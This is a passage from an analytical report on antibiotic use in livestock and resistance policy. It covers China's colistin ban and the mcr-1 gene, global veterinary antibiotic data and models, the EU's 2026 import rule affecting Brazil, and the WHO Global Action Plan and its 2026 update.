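In chicken meat the share rose from 4.9% in 2011 to 28.0% in 2014. In pigs it rose from 14.4% in 2012 to 25.4% in 2013, then fell to 20.9%. Liu and colleagues warned that they had too few meat samples to represent the country. Because the gene was more common in pigs than in patients, they also inferred that it had probably spread from animals to people. That is plausible, since farms used colistin in bulk and Chinese hospitals hardly used it. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the pig samples were ordinary gut bacteria and the patients' samples came from infections. In *Changes in colistin resistance and mcr-1 abundance in Escherichia coli*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2020) reported that by 2016, when the gene had spread further, 14.3% of people attending hospitals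 for routine examinations carried *E. coli* with *mcr-1*.

The gene existed decades before it was discovered and had already spread beyond China. Researchers who re-examined stored bacteria found it in Dutch supermarket chicken from 2009 (Skov and Monnet, *Plasmid-mediated colistin resistance (mcr-1 gene)*, 2016) and in three *E. coli* samples from the 1980s (Infectious Disease News, *Researchers warn of mcr-1 spread as China OKs colistin use in humans*, 2017). Within a few years of the discovery, researchers had found it in more than 50 countries.

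### Seventeen months to a ban

Liu and colleagues published their findings in November 2015. On July 26, 2016, the Ministry of Agriculture announced that it would ban colistin as a growth promoter, according to IBF's *UK-China collaboration informs animal feed antibiotic ban*. *Prevalence of mcr-1 in Colonized Inpatients, China, 2011–2019* (Shen, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) reports that pilot reductions began in November 2016 and the full ban took effect on April 30, 2017. In the United States, the FDA made a proposal on penicillin and tetracyclines in feed in 1977, but farmers did not stop using them for growth until nearly 40 years later.

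China could move faster partly because one ministry controlled veterinary drugs. The ministry assessed colistin's safety and ended its use as a growth promoter under existing regulations, according to FAO's summary of *Announcement No. 2428 of the Ministry of Agriculture*. The FDA would have had to hold hearings. The Chinese government also had easy access to the discoverers. Jianzhong Shen of China Agricultural University, who had helped lead the research, worked with officials on what it meant for policy, according to Bioscience Today.

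Farmers lost little from the ban because they could switch to antibiotics that doctors don't use, supplemented by traditional Chinese medicines. Sales of colistin premix were $71.5 million in 2015, about $1 for each tonne of pork and poultry China produced. The drug must have been worth more than that to the farmers who bought it, but they lost only the difference in value between colistin and its substitutes.

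The discovery was also unusually hard to ignore. Resistance tends to build up gradually across many drugs and bacteria, but this was a single gene, found in both food and patients, that threatened a drug Chinese hospitals were about to need. China approved colistin for patients in January 2017, three months before the full ban. The ban therefore had a direct benefit for China even if other countries did nothing, so it had less reason to free ride.

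### Before and after

Wang and colleagues compared China before and after the ban, using industry records, national surveillance and their own samples. The last column below is calculated from their full counts, so it can differ slightly from values calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production of colistin premix | 27,170 tonnes (2015) | 2,497 tonnes (2018) | −91% |
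| Pig samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 34.0% (2015–16) | 5.1% (2017–18) | −85% |
| Chicken samples with colistin-resistant *E. coli* | 18.1% (2015–16) | 5.0% (2017–18) | −73% |
| People carrying *E. coli* with *mcr-1* | 14.3% (2016) | 6.3% (2019) | −56% |
| *E. coli* infections resistant to colistin | 1.7% (2015–16) | 1.3% (2018–19) | −21% |

Chance can't explain these falls, because the surveys covered about 6,200 pig samples, 5,500 chicken samples and 10,000 people. But the benefit was smallest in human infections, where it mattered most. Of the 59,385 *E. coli* infections recorded in 2018–19, roughly 200 fewer were resistant than would have been at the earlier rate. Some of the resistance in these infections probably came from chromosomal mutations, which have less to do with farms, and hospitals had also begun using colistin.

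Wang and colleagues also tested droppings from 118 farms in four provinces. Between the summers of 2017 and 2018, the average colistin residue fell from 191.1 to 7.5 micrograms per kilogram, and the median level of *mcr-1* fell by more than three-quarters. The 2017 samples were taken after the ban, so some animals had still been getting the drug.

Bioscience Today reports that the ban removed more than 8,000 tonnes of colistin, while UKRI's *Bacterial resistance findings prompts China ban on animal feed antibiotic* gives more than 24,000. The larger figure closely matches the fall in premix production, so it probably includes the carrier as well as the drug.

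Two measurements can't show when a decline began, so monthly data are more useful here. Shen and colleagues tracked *mcr-1* by month in 13,630 stool samples from hospital inpatients, collected from April 2011 to December 2019. Fewer than 3% carried the gene before late 2013. The share climbed steeply from May 2015, peaked in October 2016 and began falling the next month, when the pilot reductions started. It dropped sharply again after the full ban, and from August 2018 it fluctuated around 5.3%. They concluded that carriage responded within a month of the ban. That is too precise, because they averaged each month with its neighbours and estimated seven missing months, but the order of events fits the policy.

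The *mcr-1* gene followed much the same course in another bacterium, *Salmonella*. *Carriage and Transmission of mcr-1 in Salmonella Typhimurium* reports tests for the gene in 5,354 *Salmonella* samples from patients with diarrhoea in Guangdong. The gene first appeared in these samples in 2012, spread rapidly from 2013 to 2016 and declined sharply from 2017.

### Other explanations for the decline

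None of these studies had a control group. China banned colistin just after *mcr-1* had peaked in patients, so some of the fall might have happened without the ban, as it can when a hospital starts a stewardship programme after a bad year. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the large fitness cost of carrying *mcr-1* may also have limited its spread, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds short-term impact of China's ban on colistin for animals* (2020). That fitness cost would also help a ban to work.

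Chinese farms were cutting back on other antibiotics at the same time. Figures in Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), *Current status and trends in antimicrobial use in food animals in China*, imply that total use fell by about 29% between 2017 and 2018, as a national plan for animals took effect. This drop may have reduced co-selection for *mcr-1*, so the colistin ban may not be the only cause of the decline in resistance.

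*Withdrawal of Colistin Reduces Incidence of mcr-1-Harboring IncX4-Type Plasmids* provides the most useful evidence against these alternatives, because it also tracked other resistance genes on the same farm. After the withdrawal, *mcr-1* became less common but unrelated resistance changed little. If better hygiene or lower antibiotic use in general had caused the decline, other kinds of resistance should have fallen too. The study is too small to support strong conclusions, and it can't rule out that *mcr-1* was declining on its own. An independent evaluation would also help, since Jianzhong Shen and the British microbiologist Timothy Walsh took part in the discovery, the policy work and Wang and colleagues' study.

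### Where *mcr-1* persisted

CIDRAP reported that colistin resistance did not fall in chickens in five provinces and rose in people in 12. Vets could still prescribe colistin to treat sick animals and control disease in herds, and hospital use was growing. Walsh had warned in 2017 that moving the drug from farms to clinics might reduce resistance in the community but increase it in hospitals, where resistant infections may be harder to treat. The increases in people are consistent with his warning, but they don't show whether veterinary or hospital use was responsible.

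Longer-run data on poultry show a smaller decline than Wang and colleagues found. *Mobile Colistin Resistance (mcr) Gene-Containing Organisms in Poultry Sector* pooled published data from China and found *mcr-1* in 1,262 of 6,703 *E. coli* samples (19%) from 2016 and earlier, and in 335 of 2,689 (12%) from 2017 to May 2023. The earlier group includes years before the gene became common, which makes the decline look smaller than it was, and the pooled studies sampled different farms in different ways. Even so, the gene had not disappeared from poultry, and among inpatients it was still more common in 2019 than in 2011–13.

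Co-selection may help explain why. The plasmid that Liu and colleagues first found carried no resistance to other drugs, but in Guangdong's *Salmonella*, *mcr-1* persisted mainly on another type of plasmid, in strains that often had other important resistance genes. Wang and colleagues also cautioned that some variants of a similar gene, *mcr-3*, burden bacteria less than *mcr-1* does and could replace it.

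### The wider ban of 2020

In July 2019, China extended the policy to all growth promoters except traditional Chinese medicines. Under the Ministry of Agriculture and Rural Affairs' *Announcement No. 194* (2019), drug companies had to stop making the banned products from January 2020, and feed companies had to stop adding them from July 2020. Farmers could use up existing feed until the end of that year. Where the ministry had approved a drug both for growth and for preventing or treating disease, it withdrew only the approval for growth. Farmers could therefore still give some of the same drugs to healthy animals to prevent disease, as in the United States.

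Zhao and colleagues found that growth promotion fell from 51.8% of farm antibiotic use in 2018 to 28.7% in 2020. Total use still rose from about 29,800 to 32,800 tonnes, because other uses grew by about 9,000 tonnes while growth promotion fell by about 6,000. They suggest that farmers were treating more infections after losing the growth promoters, as Danish pig farmers had. They also mention changes in animal production and a drop in drug exports during the pandemic.

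The 2020 figure doesn't show the wider ban's full effect because that was a transition year. Livestock antibiotic use was almost the same in 2021, at 32,500 tonnes, according to ministry figures in eFeedLink's *Antibiotic use in China's livestock farms on "continuous" drop* (2022). That was well below the 41,800 tonnes used in 2017, but most of the reduction came before the wider ban, and the decline was not continuous.

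### Other countries follow

*Validation of Recombinase Polymerase Amplification with In-House Lateral Flow Assay* lists Thailand, Japan, Vietnam, Indonesia, Malaysia, India and Australia among the countries that have banned colistin as a growth promoter since 2017. China's example may have encouraged some of them, but they had also seen the evidence about *mcr-1* themselves. China itself acted 11 years after the EU.

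China's results may not apply to these countries. On pig farms in central Thailand, the share of pigs with *mcr* genes fluctuated between 3.3% and 53.3% from 2017 to 2020, after farmers had stopped using colistin to promote growth. The swings may partly reflect small samples, but there was no steady decline like China's.

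## Has veterinary antibiotic use shifted to countries with weaker rules?

Limits on farm antibiotics achieve less than they seem to if meat production moves to countries without them. Suppose farms in a strict country use 40 mg of antibiotics per kilogram of animal and farms in a lax one use 120 mg. If 10,000 tonnes of pig production moves from the strict country to the lax one, antibiotic use falls by 400 kg in the first and rises by 1,200 kg in the second. There is only weak evidence that production has moved this way on a large scale. Asia accounts for most antibiotic use in animals and most of its projected growth, but rising demand for meat explains that growth better than production moving to escape European rules.

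### What governments report

The World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body with 183 members, has asked governments since 2015 how much of each antimicrobial their countries use in animals. It keeps the answers, which are mostly sales and import figures, in a database called ANIMUSE. Reporting is voluntary, and WOAH publishes only regional totals unless a government agrees to release its own figures. By January 2025, 39 members had agreed.

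WOAH's *Annual Report on Antimicrobial Agents Intended for Use in Animals* (2025) puts use in 2022 at 70,648 tonnes, based on reports from 107 countries and territories with 71% of the world's farm animals by weight. The report's best-known finding, a 5% fall in use per kilogram of animal between 2020 and 2022, covers only the 85 countries and territories, with 62% of the animals, that supplied figures for all three years. WOAH's *An overview of antimicrobials use* (2025) shows that use rose by 6%, from 102 mg per kg in 2020 to 107.9 in 2021, and then fell by 10%, to 97 in 2022.

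More recent figures also point to a small decline. *WOAH's 2026 State of the World's Animal Health Report Is Out*, from Vet Candy, reports a 4% fall between 2022 and 2024. According to Obinna in the newspaper Vanguard, a WOAH officer put the fall between 2019 and 2024 at 3%. All three figures probably cover different groups of countries, because otherwise use would have had to rise by about 6% between 2019 and 2020.

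Reported regional trends can be wrong by a wide margin. WOAH once reported that use in Africa had risen by 179%, then traced the figure to faults in some countries' data systems. Its corrected figures show a 52% rise from 2019 to 2022 but a 20% fall from 2020 to 2022. WOAH (2026), reporting on an expert meeting, notes that fewer members are supplying data, though the quality is improving. In 2025 WOAH asked members for their 2030 targets for reducing use. Twelve replied, four of them had a target, and none gave a percentage. The 2024 United Nations declaration didn't set a percentage for farms either.

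### Adjusting for the weight of animals

WOAH divides the weight of antimicrobials by the total weight of live animals (biomass), so that a country doesn't look worse just because it has more livestock. If a country's animal biomass grows by 20% and its antibiotic use by 10%, use per kilogram falls by about 8%. That is a fair measure of farmers' restraint, but bacteria in that country are still exposed to more antibiotic than before. The 5% global fall in use per kilogram could also have happened without any fall in total tonnes, if animal biomass grew by about 5%.

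The adjustment doesn't remove differences between species. *Global trends in antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* (Mulchandani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that pigs get 173 mg of antimicrobials per kg, cattle 60 and chickens 35. Replacing some cattle with pigs would raise a country's average even if farmers didn't change how they treated either animal.

Researchers also assume different weights for animals. The population correction unit, which the EU uses, applies a standard weight to each kind of animal. Acosta, Tirkaso and colleagues (2025), in *The future of antibiotic use in livestock*, argue that this treats too many young animals as adults, and they use separate weights for each age group and farming system. They estimate global use in 2019 at 110,777 tonnes with the new method, 11% more than the 99,414 tonnes they get with the old one.

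### How models fill in the missing countries

WOAH doesn't estimate use in countries that don't report, but the modellers do.

| Estimate | Starting point (tonnes) | Projection (tonnes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Trends in Antimicrobial Use in Food Animals from 2017 to 2030* | 93,309 (2017) | 104,079 (2030) | +11.5% |
| Mulchandani and colleagues | 99,502 (2020) | 107,472 (2030) | +8.0% |
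| Acosta and colleagues | 110,777 (2019) | 143,481 (2040) | +29.5% |

Acosta and colleagues, most of whom work at FAO, assume that countries that don't report their antibiotic use give their animals as much per kilogram of body weight as reporting countries in the same region. Suppose a region has 500 million kg of farm animals. The reporting countries have 300 million kg and use 30 tonnes of antibiotics, or 100 mg per kg. The model applies the same rate to the other 200 million kg, adding 20 tonnes for a total of 50. If the non-reporting countries use 200 mg per kg, the true total is 70 tonnes. The error could go either way, because countries that don't count their antibiotics may well use more of them, but some are poor and their farmers can't afford many.

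Mulchandani and colleagues use a statistical model based on public data from 42 countries to predict antibiotic use in 187 others. They then adjust the results to match WOAH's average for each continent. Their uncertainty interval for 2020 is very wide, from about 69,000 to 198,000 tonnes. They rank Australia as the world's fifth-largest user, although it had published no data since 2010. That ranking may reflect the model more than actual use on Australian farms, since the model assigns sheep 243 mg per kg, more than it assigns pigs, and Australia has a lot of sheep.

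Countries missing from WOAH's data explain most of the gap between its total and the models. If the unreported 29% of animals received antibiotics at the same rate as the rest, WOAH's 70,648 tonnes would become about 99,500, almost exactly what Mulchandani and colleagues estimate for 2020. The match is partly luck, because the years and the animals covered differ. Two of the three models in the table also rely on WOAH's data, so they aren't independent checks on its total.

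The projected 29.5% rise is compatible with the 5% fall. WOAH measured past use per kilogram, while Acosta and colleagues projected future tonnes, assuming that use per kilogram stays at its 2019 level. All the growth in their main scenario comes from having more animals. Their interval for 2040, 123,979 to 163,789 tonnes, covers uncertainty about the number of animals but not about how much antibiotic farmers will give them.

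Starting from 2019 probably makes the rise look steeper. African swine fever had just killed large numbers of pigs, particularly in Asia, so some of the projected growth is herds recovering. In the projection, use rises by 18.6% between 2019 and 2030 but by only 9% in the following decade. WHO's *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026) repeats the 29.5% but gives the 2040 total as 142,481 tonnes. This looks like a typing error, because a 29.5% rise from 110,777 gives about 143,500.

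### More meat or more intensive farming?

Population growth and rising incomes increase demand for meat, milk and eggs, so farmers keep more animals. Acosta and colleagues project that most of the extra antibiotic use will be in Asia and the Pacific.

| Region | Projected use in 2040 (tonnes) | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 92,687 | +41.1% |
| South America | 27,197 | +19.6% |
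| Africa | 8,173 | +40.8% |
| North America | 7,922 | −3.1% |
| Europe | 7,501 | +0.6% |

This pattern fits the demand explanation but can't confirm it. The model projects animal numbers from past trends and population growth, then multiplies them by a fixed rate of antibiotic use, so any growth in use that it projects comes from animal numbers, even if farmers change their rate of use.

Intensive farming could also raise antibiotic use per animal, because infections spread easily in crowded barns and farmers may give antibiotics routinely to prevent them. *Antimicrobial Usage in Animals* (Suwanthada, 2026), a presentation by a WOAH officer, reports that Asia and the Pacific use two to three times as much per kilogram of animal as other regions. Intensive pig and poultry farms could explain the difference, but so could weaker rules or different animals. Use per kilogram in the region fell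 by 2% between 2020 and 2022, so there is no sign that intensification is currently pushing it up. Suwanthada cautions that the data cover only about 60% of the region's animals and that the longer trend is unclear.

There may be an error in a figure from Mulchandani and colleagues that seems to support intensification, a projected rise in average use worldwide from 79.3 to 85.6 mg per kg by 2030. This 8% increase is the same as the increase they project in tonnes used, which would mean that the total weight of livestock doesn't grow. But their projection depends on growing herds, so they may have calculated the 2030 average with the animal weights for 2020 by mistake.

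Chickens are a better test, because poultry farming has become larger and more industrial. Estimated use in chickens fell from 148 mg per kg in 2010 to 68 in 2017 and 35 in 2020. Some of that fall may have come from farms switching to ionophores, antiparasitic drugs that also kill some bacteria but that most countries leave out of their antibiotic figures. Between 2013 and 2017, British use of medically important antibiotics (apparently in poultry) fell from 94 to 14 tonnes, while use of ionophores rose from 209 to 281 tonnes. Still, intensive farms can clearly manage with less of the medically important antibiotics.

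Cutting use per animal could also reduce total use more than limiting the number of animals. In the projections, the lowest plausible number of animals reduces use in 2040 by about 14%, while halving use per kilogram reduces it by 50%. Doing both reduces it by 56.8%. Obinna quotes an FAO official as saying that better animal health and farm management could cut antibiotic use by up to 57%. That figure appears to come from the combined scenario, in which the researchers assumed that use per kilogram would halve and didn't test whether better management could achieve this.

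### Have farms moved to escape the rules?

To show displacement, evidence would need to show that meat production fell, or grew more slowly, where rules tightened, and that other countries supplied the missing meat using more antibiotics per animal. Rising antibiotic use in Asia is not enough by itself. Neither projection tests for displacement, because neither tracks trade in meat. Mulchandani and colleagues point out that WOAH keeps national figures confidential, which makes it hard to trace the antibiotics used to produce a country's imports.

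Several facts suggest that little antibiotic use has moved from Europe to other countries. EU sales per kilogram of livestock fell 24% between 2018 and 2024. Moving farms abroad would not by itself lower that figure, because it removes the animals from the calculation along with their drugs, though it could contribute if the heaviest users were the ones that left. Danish pork production kept growing after the country banned growth promoters, and the ban added only about 1% to costs. A saving that small is unlikely to persuade many companies to build farms on another continent, though stricter limits on preventive use might cost more.

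Asia's projected increase, about 27,000 tonnes, is also too large for a shift from Europe to explain. All of Europe's livestock used about 7,500 tonnes in 2019. Even if every European farm animal moved to Asia and received three times as much antibiotic, use there would rise by only about 22,000 tonnes.

Much of the growth is also in countries that sell little meat to Europe. Mulchandani and colleagues project the largest percentage rise, 44%, in Pakistan. The EU's current list of approved exporters includes Pakistan only for casings, the animal intestines that hold sausages. India, the third-largest user, is allowed to sell the EU farmed fish, eggs, honey and casings, but no beef, pork or poultry meat. Antibiotic use could still shift indirectly if European farmers lost customers in Asia or the Middle East to cheaper producers with looser rules.

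China, the largest user, tightened its rules while it was still raising enormous numbers of animals. Mulchandani and colleagues attribute to China most of the fall in WOAH's global total of antibiotic use in animals between 2016 and 2018, so China does not fit the idea that use shifts to countries with weaker rules.

Brazil is the most plausible case of displacement. It is the world's largest exporter of beef and poultry and the second-largest user of veterinary antibiotics. Mulchandani and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it largely lacked a legal framework for their use. But Brazil publishes no figures on that use, so nobody outside the government can compare it with exports year by year. Brazil's plentiful land and feed would also make it a large exporter under any rules.

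### Countries that still use growth promoters

In WOAH's 2025 report, 34 of 157 countries and territories still used antimicrobials to promote growth, and 112 said they no longer authorised it. About 80% of those 34 were in the Americas or in Asia and the Pacific. Eight countries reported still using colistin for this purpose.

The latest figure is that 19% of WOAH members still use growth promoters, according to Vet Candy and Faunalytics' *Chronic Underinvestment In Animal Health Puts Everyone At Risk*, which both cite WOAH's *The State of the World's Animal Health 2026* (May 2026). This may not be a real improvement on the 22% in the previous report, because it is unclear which members the percentage covers. It means about 35 countries if it covers all 183 members, or 30 if it covers a group of about 157. The longer trend is clearer. Euromeat News' *Antibiotics still used to boost animal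 growth, says OIE* (OIE is WOAH's former abbreviation) reports that an early survey found 60 countries using growth promoters and the next found 45.

A count of countries gives a small island the same weight as Brazil, relies on what governments say about their own farms, and leaves out preventive use.

### Europe's rule for imported meat

Since 3 September 2026, the EU has applied some of its limits on antimicrobial use in farming to imports. Foreign farmers who supply the EU may not use antimicrobials to promote growth or increase yield, or use any that the EU reserves for treating people. The rule leaves out the EU's restrictions on routine preventive use, so a foreign farm can use antimicrobials preventively in ways that a European competitor can't and still sell to the EU.

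The EU relies on exporting countries' governments to check compliance. BRC's *Brazilian Imports Restrictions*, a notice for British retailers, explains that the exporting country must be on an approved list and that each consignment needs an official certificate. Testing meat at the border would not be enough, because an animal can clear a drug from its body before slaughter, and a trace of the drug doesn't show why the farmer gave it. The system therefore depends on how well foreign officials know what happens on farms in their countries.

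The list is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1189* (2026), which approves countries product by product. A country can also qualify by making its exports only from animals or products that come from the EU or another approved country. Governments only have to give guarantees for the animals and products they export to the EU, so they can keep looser rules at home. The United States is on the list for beef, pork and poultry, although American law still allows some antibiotics for growth promotion.

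Thailand is on the list for poultry, eggs and farmed fish, but not for pork. Mulchandani and colleagues estimated that its farms used 337.8 mg of antibiotics per kg in 2020, the most of any country. This is consistent with farms using less on animals raised for export than on those raised for home consumption, but the estimate covers all livestock and doesn't separate out exporters. Veterinary Practice News' *Responsible antimicrobial use in animals highlighted in global report* cites a 49% reduction in Thailand's use from 2017 to 2019.

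Brazil lost its approval to export beef, poultry, horse products, farmed fish, honey and casings to the EU. Brussels Signal's *EU bans Brazilian meat imports from September over antibiotic abuse* (2026) says that the EU cited Brazil's use of growth promoters, but the regulation says only that the Commission had not received information guaranteeing that Brazil would comply by the deadline. Zootecnica International's *EU suspension puts Brazilian animal-protein exports at risk* confirms that the decision did not rest on faults in particular shipments, and estimates the affected exports at $1.84 billion a year.

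The Brazilian government said the decision surprised it and promised to seek a reversal. It defends its food-safety system as robust and internationally recognised (Just Food, *Brazil contests EU planned suspension on animal product imports*). Brazil's meat industry denies that its products pose any health problem (Gilio, Capuzzi and Yoshida, 2026, *European Union rule on antimicrobials raises concerns about Brazilian meat*). These replies don't fully address the EU's concern, because meat can be safe to eat even if the animal received growth promoters. The harm comes from resistance that develops on the farm, which food-safety checks aren't designed to measure.

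Brazil has a stronger practical complaint. A Commission spokesperson told Agriland, in *Commission*, that Brazil must ensure compliance throughout the animals' lives. Lifetime compliance is much harder to document for cattle, which may pass through several farms, than for chickens that live about six weeks on one farm.

The rule removes one incentive to move production abroad, since a company can no longer avoid Europe's ban on growth promoters by raising animals elsewhere and shipping the meat back. Its effect on Brazil's total antibiotic use depends on how exporters respond. They could stop using growth promoters everywhere, keep separate herds for Europe, or sell meat raised with growth promoters to countries without such a rule. Only stopping everywhere would reduce antibiotic use on the farms that supply Brazilians.

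## What did the Global Action Plan of 2015 set up, and who coordinates it?

The EU's import rule affects only foreign farms that want to sell to Europe. The broadest attempt to coordinate antibiotic use is the Global Action Plan on AMR, which WHO member states adopted in 2015 and updated in 2026. Most countries have since written national plans, and many more report data on resistance than before. Four international agencies jointly coordinate the work, but the plan is not binding and they cannot make a government cut its antibiotic use.

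### One deadline and no penalties

The World Health Assembly, where all of WHO's member states have a vote, adopted the plan on 26 May 2015. In its resolution (WHO, *Global action plan on antimicrobial resistance*, 2015), the Assembly "requests" action from WHO's director-general but only "urges" it from governments. The director-general works for the Assembly, so its requests are instructions. They included setting up a global surveillance programme and reporting on progress every two years. Governments can ignore the Assembly's urging without breaking any law, and the Assembly invites them to adapt the plan to their own priorities.

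WHO's members do have some binding duties under the International Health Regulations, such as reporting events that could become international health emergencies. These might include a dangerous new form of resistance, but they don't include routine overprescribing.

WHO's *Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance* (2015) has five objectives: to raise awareness of resistance, improve knowledge through surveillance and research, prevent infections, make better use of antimicrobials in people and animals, and make the economic case for investing in new drugs, tests and vaccines. For each objective, the plan lists actions for governments, WHO and other organisations, and suggests a measure of success. The measure for better use of antimicrobials is how far consumption falls, with an allowance for places where people need more antibiotics. WHO didn't specify how large the fall should be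 or when it should happen.

The Global Action Plan's one concrete demand was that every member state have a national action plan within two years, which a government could meet by publishing a document. WHO also promised that each country could choose which actions to take first. This made sense because a uniform cut in antibiotic use would have been wrong for countries where people die because they can't get the drugs. But WHO could have proposed different targets for different countries.

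### How three agencies became four

Resistance concerns several international agencies because bacteria spread between people, animals and the environment. WHO deals with human health, FAO with food and farming, and WOAH with animal health. In 2010 they agreed to share responsibility for health risks that pass between animals and people, an arrangement known as the Tripartite. The governing bodies of FAO and WOAH adopted the Global Action Plan after WHO's members did.

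The environment was largely missing, although drug factories, hospital wastewater and manure can all carry antibiotics or resistant bacteria into rivers and soil. In a 2019 resolution, WHO's members encouraged the three agencies and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to "establish clear coordination". UNEP joined the three agencies in 2022 to form the Quadripartite.

WHO hosts the agencies' joint secretariat. According to WHO's *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), the secretariat's shared work includes public campaigns, surveillance that combines human and animal data, research priorities and help for national regulators. It also supports a trust fund for work in individual countries. WOAH's *Updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026-2036* (2026) describes how the secretariat put together the final draft when the agencies revised the Global Action Plan.

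The secretariat can't give the agencies orders, because each agency answers to its own members. The 2026 update therefore had to go to four governing bodies. WOAH's members adopted it on 21 May 2026 and WHO's did two days later, while FAO and UNEP were still going through their approval processes (WOAH, 2026).

The Global Leaders Group on AMR is one of two other bodies that try to widen support for the plan. Its first co-chairs were the prime ministers of Barbados and Bangladesh. The group lobbies governments at a high level, and its members may be able to reach a president or finance minister more easily than a technical office can, but it has no authority over any government.

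The AMR Multi-Stakeholder Partnership Platform brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. It ran open online consultations on the 2026 update, and Fletcher (2026), in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*, reports that it scheduled a meeting in Rome for November 2026. The platform lets people outside government try to influence the plan, but it can't hold them to promises they make there. A separate independent panel is meant to supply scientific advice.

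### What each agency can require

| Agency | Main work on AMR | What it can require of states |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Collects data on resistance and antimicrobial use in people, and ranks drugs by medical importance | Reports of possible international health emergencies, but no limits on prescribing |
| FAO | Collects data on resistance in food and farming, and advises governments and farmers | No limits on farm use |
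| WOAH | Collects data on antimicrobial use in animals, and sets animal-health standards | Reports of certain animal diseases, but not of antimicrobial use |
| UNEP | Studies and advises on pollution from drugs and resistant microbes | No limits on discharges from factories, hospitals or farms |

Some of the agencies' standards carry more weight than advice because the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses them as benchmarks in trade disputes. These are WOAH's animal-health standards and the food standards of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which FAO and WHO run jointly. A country can set stricter import rules but may have to justify them scientifically. Meat-exporting countries therefore have a reason to resist strict standards, even though no standard can force them to change their own farming.

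### The Codex dispute over growth promoters

A 2005 Codex code of practice called for countries to phase out growth promoters "in the absence of risk analysis" (FAO, 2015), and WHO used the same phrase in the 2015 Global Action Plan. This wording left a large exception. If two countries allow farmers to feed the same antibiotic to healthy pigs, but only one has analysed the risk and accepted it, that country can keep using the drug while the other should stop, even though the bacteria face the same selection pressure in both.

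WHO soon took a stricter position than the plan its members had adopted. Its 2017 guidelines on medically important antimicrobials in farm animals recommended that farmers stop using these drugs to promote growth altogether and stop giving them to healthy animals to prevent disease. The US Department of Agriculture objected that sound science didn't support the guidelines. It also complained that WHO had published them just before a Codex task force was due to start revising the code.

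The health and farming agencies held fairly similar positions on growth promoters. WOAH calls for a total ban, starting with the drugs that are critically important for people. José Graziano da Silva, then head of FAO, said that growth promotion "should be phased out immediately", according to 3tres3's *FAO chief calls for halting the use of antimicrobial medicines*. The main obstacle was that Codex texts need broad agreement among governments, including those whose farmers use growth promoters.

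WHO co-sponsored Codex but also wrote the stricter guidelines, so governments could cite WHO to justify banning growth promoters or Codex to justify keeping them. The gap narrowed in 2021, when Codex members revised the code to reject growth promotion with medically important drugs. They still allowed it with other antimicrobials if a government had evaluated the risk to human health.

### What changed in 2026

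| | 2015 plan | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Five | Six, with one devoted to governance, financing and accountability |
| Preventing infection | An objective and one of five guiding principles | The main emphasis |
| Environment | Mostly guidance for the agencies to write | Actions for governments on wastewater, drug factories and monitoring |
| Deaths associated with bacterial AMR | No numeric target | 10% reduction by 2030 |
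| Antimicrobial use on farms | Reduction, with no figure | Reduction by 2030, with no figure |
| Growth promoters | Phase out "in the absence of risk analysis" | Phase out, "starting with" medically important drugs |

"Prevention first" was already a principle of the 2015 plan, and investment in new drugs was only part of one objective. Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate* therefore exaggerates the change when it describes the update's emphasis on prevention as a significant departure from a strategy that had focused overwhelmingly on new drugs. The update does give more detail about vaccines, sanitation and keeping farm animals healthy.

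The environmental measures are a bigger change. The 2015 plan gave governments little to do about pollution, while the update calls for them to monitor resistant microbes and drug residues in the environment and to manage waste from factories and hospitals. These measures are recommendations, like the rest of the plan, though Health Policy Watch calls them obligations.

The lack of a numerical target for farms is harder to excuse than it was in 2015, because WHO now has an estimate of what a cut would be worth. The update cites a projection that reducing antimicrobial use in livestock by 30% within five years could add $120 billion to global GDP. But it doesn't adopt 30% or any other figure as a target, so a reduction of 1% by 2030 would be enough to meet its goal.

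The new wording on growth promoters is stricter because it drops the exception for countries that have analysed the risk. "Starting with" also implies that other drugs will follow. But neither stage has a deadline, so the United States, which completed the first in 2017, could keep its other growth promoters for years. The first stage requires more change from the eight countries that recently told WOAH they still used colistin to promote growth.

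The update offers little to countries at war, where damaged water systems, crowded camps and interrupted drug supplies help resistance spread. Health Policy Watch notes that the update mentions conflict only in passing, as an item in lists. The British delegation supported the plan but asked for explicit guidance on conflict.

WHO's director-general is due to report on progress in 2027, 2029 and 2031. When WHO and WOAH members adopted the update, the agencies were still working on its monitoring framework and on guidance for carrying it out.

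### The dispute over technology transfer

The longest argument over the update was about who controls medical technology. The draft sent to WHO's Executive Board in February 2026 said that technology transfer should be "voluntary and mutually agreed". Technology transfer means sharing patents, data and manufacturing know-how, here mostly between drug companies and producers in developing countries.

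Brazil argued that voluntary terms would keep poorer countries dependent on companies elsewhere, according to Health Policy Watch's *Intellectual Property Dispute Stalls WHO Decision on Global AMR Strategy*. Colombia, Indonesia and South Africa also objected. They wanted to protect compulsory licensing, in which a government lets a manufacturer make a patented drug without the patent holder's consent. WTO rules allow this under certain conditions, which are looser in a health emergency.

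The United Kingdom and Japan wanted the board to adopt the draft without delay, and Switzerland warned against reopening it. The EU argued that mutually agreed terms encourage companies to innovate. That argument has some force for antibiotics, because doctors should use a new one sparingly, so its maker may earn little from it. Ethiopia and Nepal ended the deadlock by proposing more talks only on the disputed wording.

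The final text promotes the transfer of AMR-related technologies, "respecting international and national rules". Knowledge Ecology International, which campaigns for access to medicines, welcomed the new wording because those rules include compulsory licensing. Britain and Germany told the Assembly that they still understood the text to mean voluntary transfer, so both sides could accept the plan without giving up their positions.

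The change probably has little direct effect. The plan isn't binding, so it couldn't have taken away a country's right to issue a compulsory licence, and the new wording can't make a company share anything. Even with a licence, a manufacturer may not know how to make the drug if the patent holder won't help. Governments fought over the wording because it might set a precedent. The same disagreement was holding up part of WHO's Pandemic Agreement, where the terms for sharing technology matter much more.

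### Is anyone in charge?

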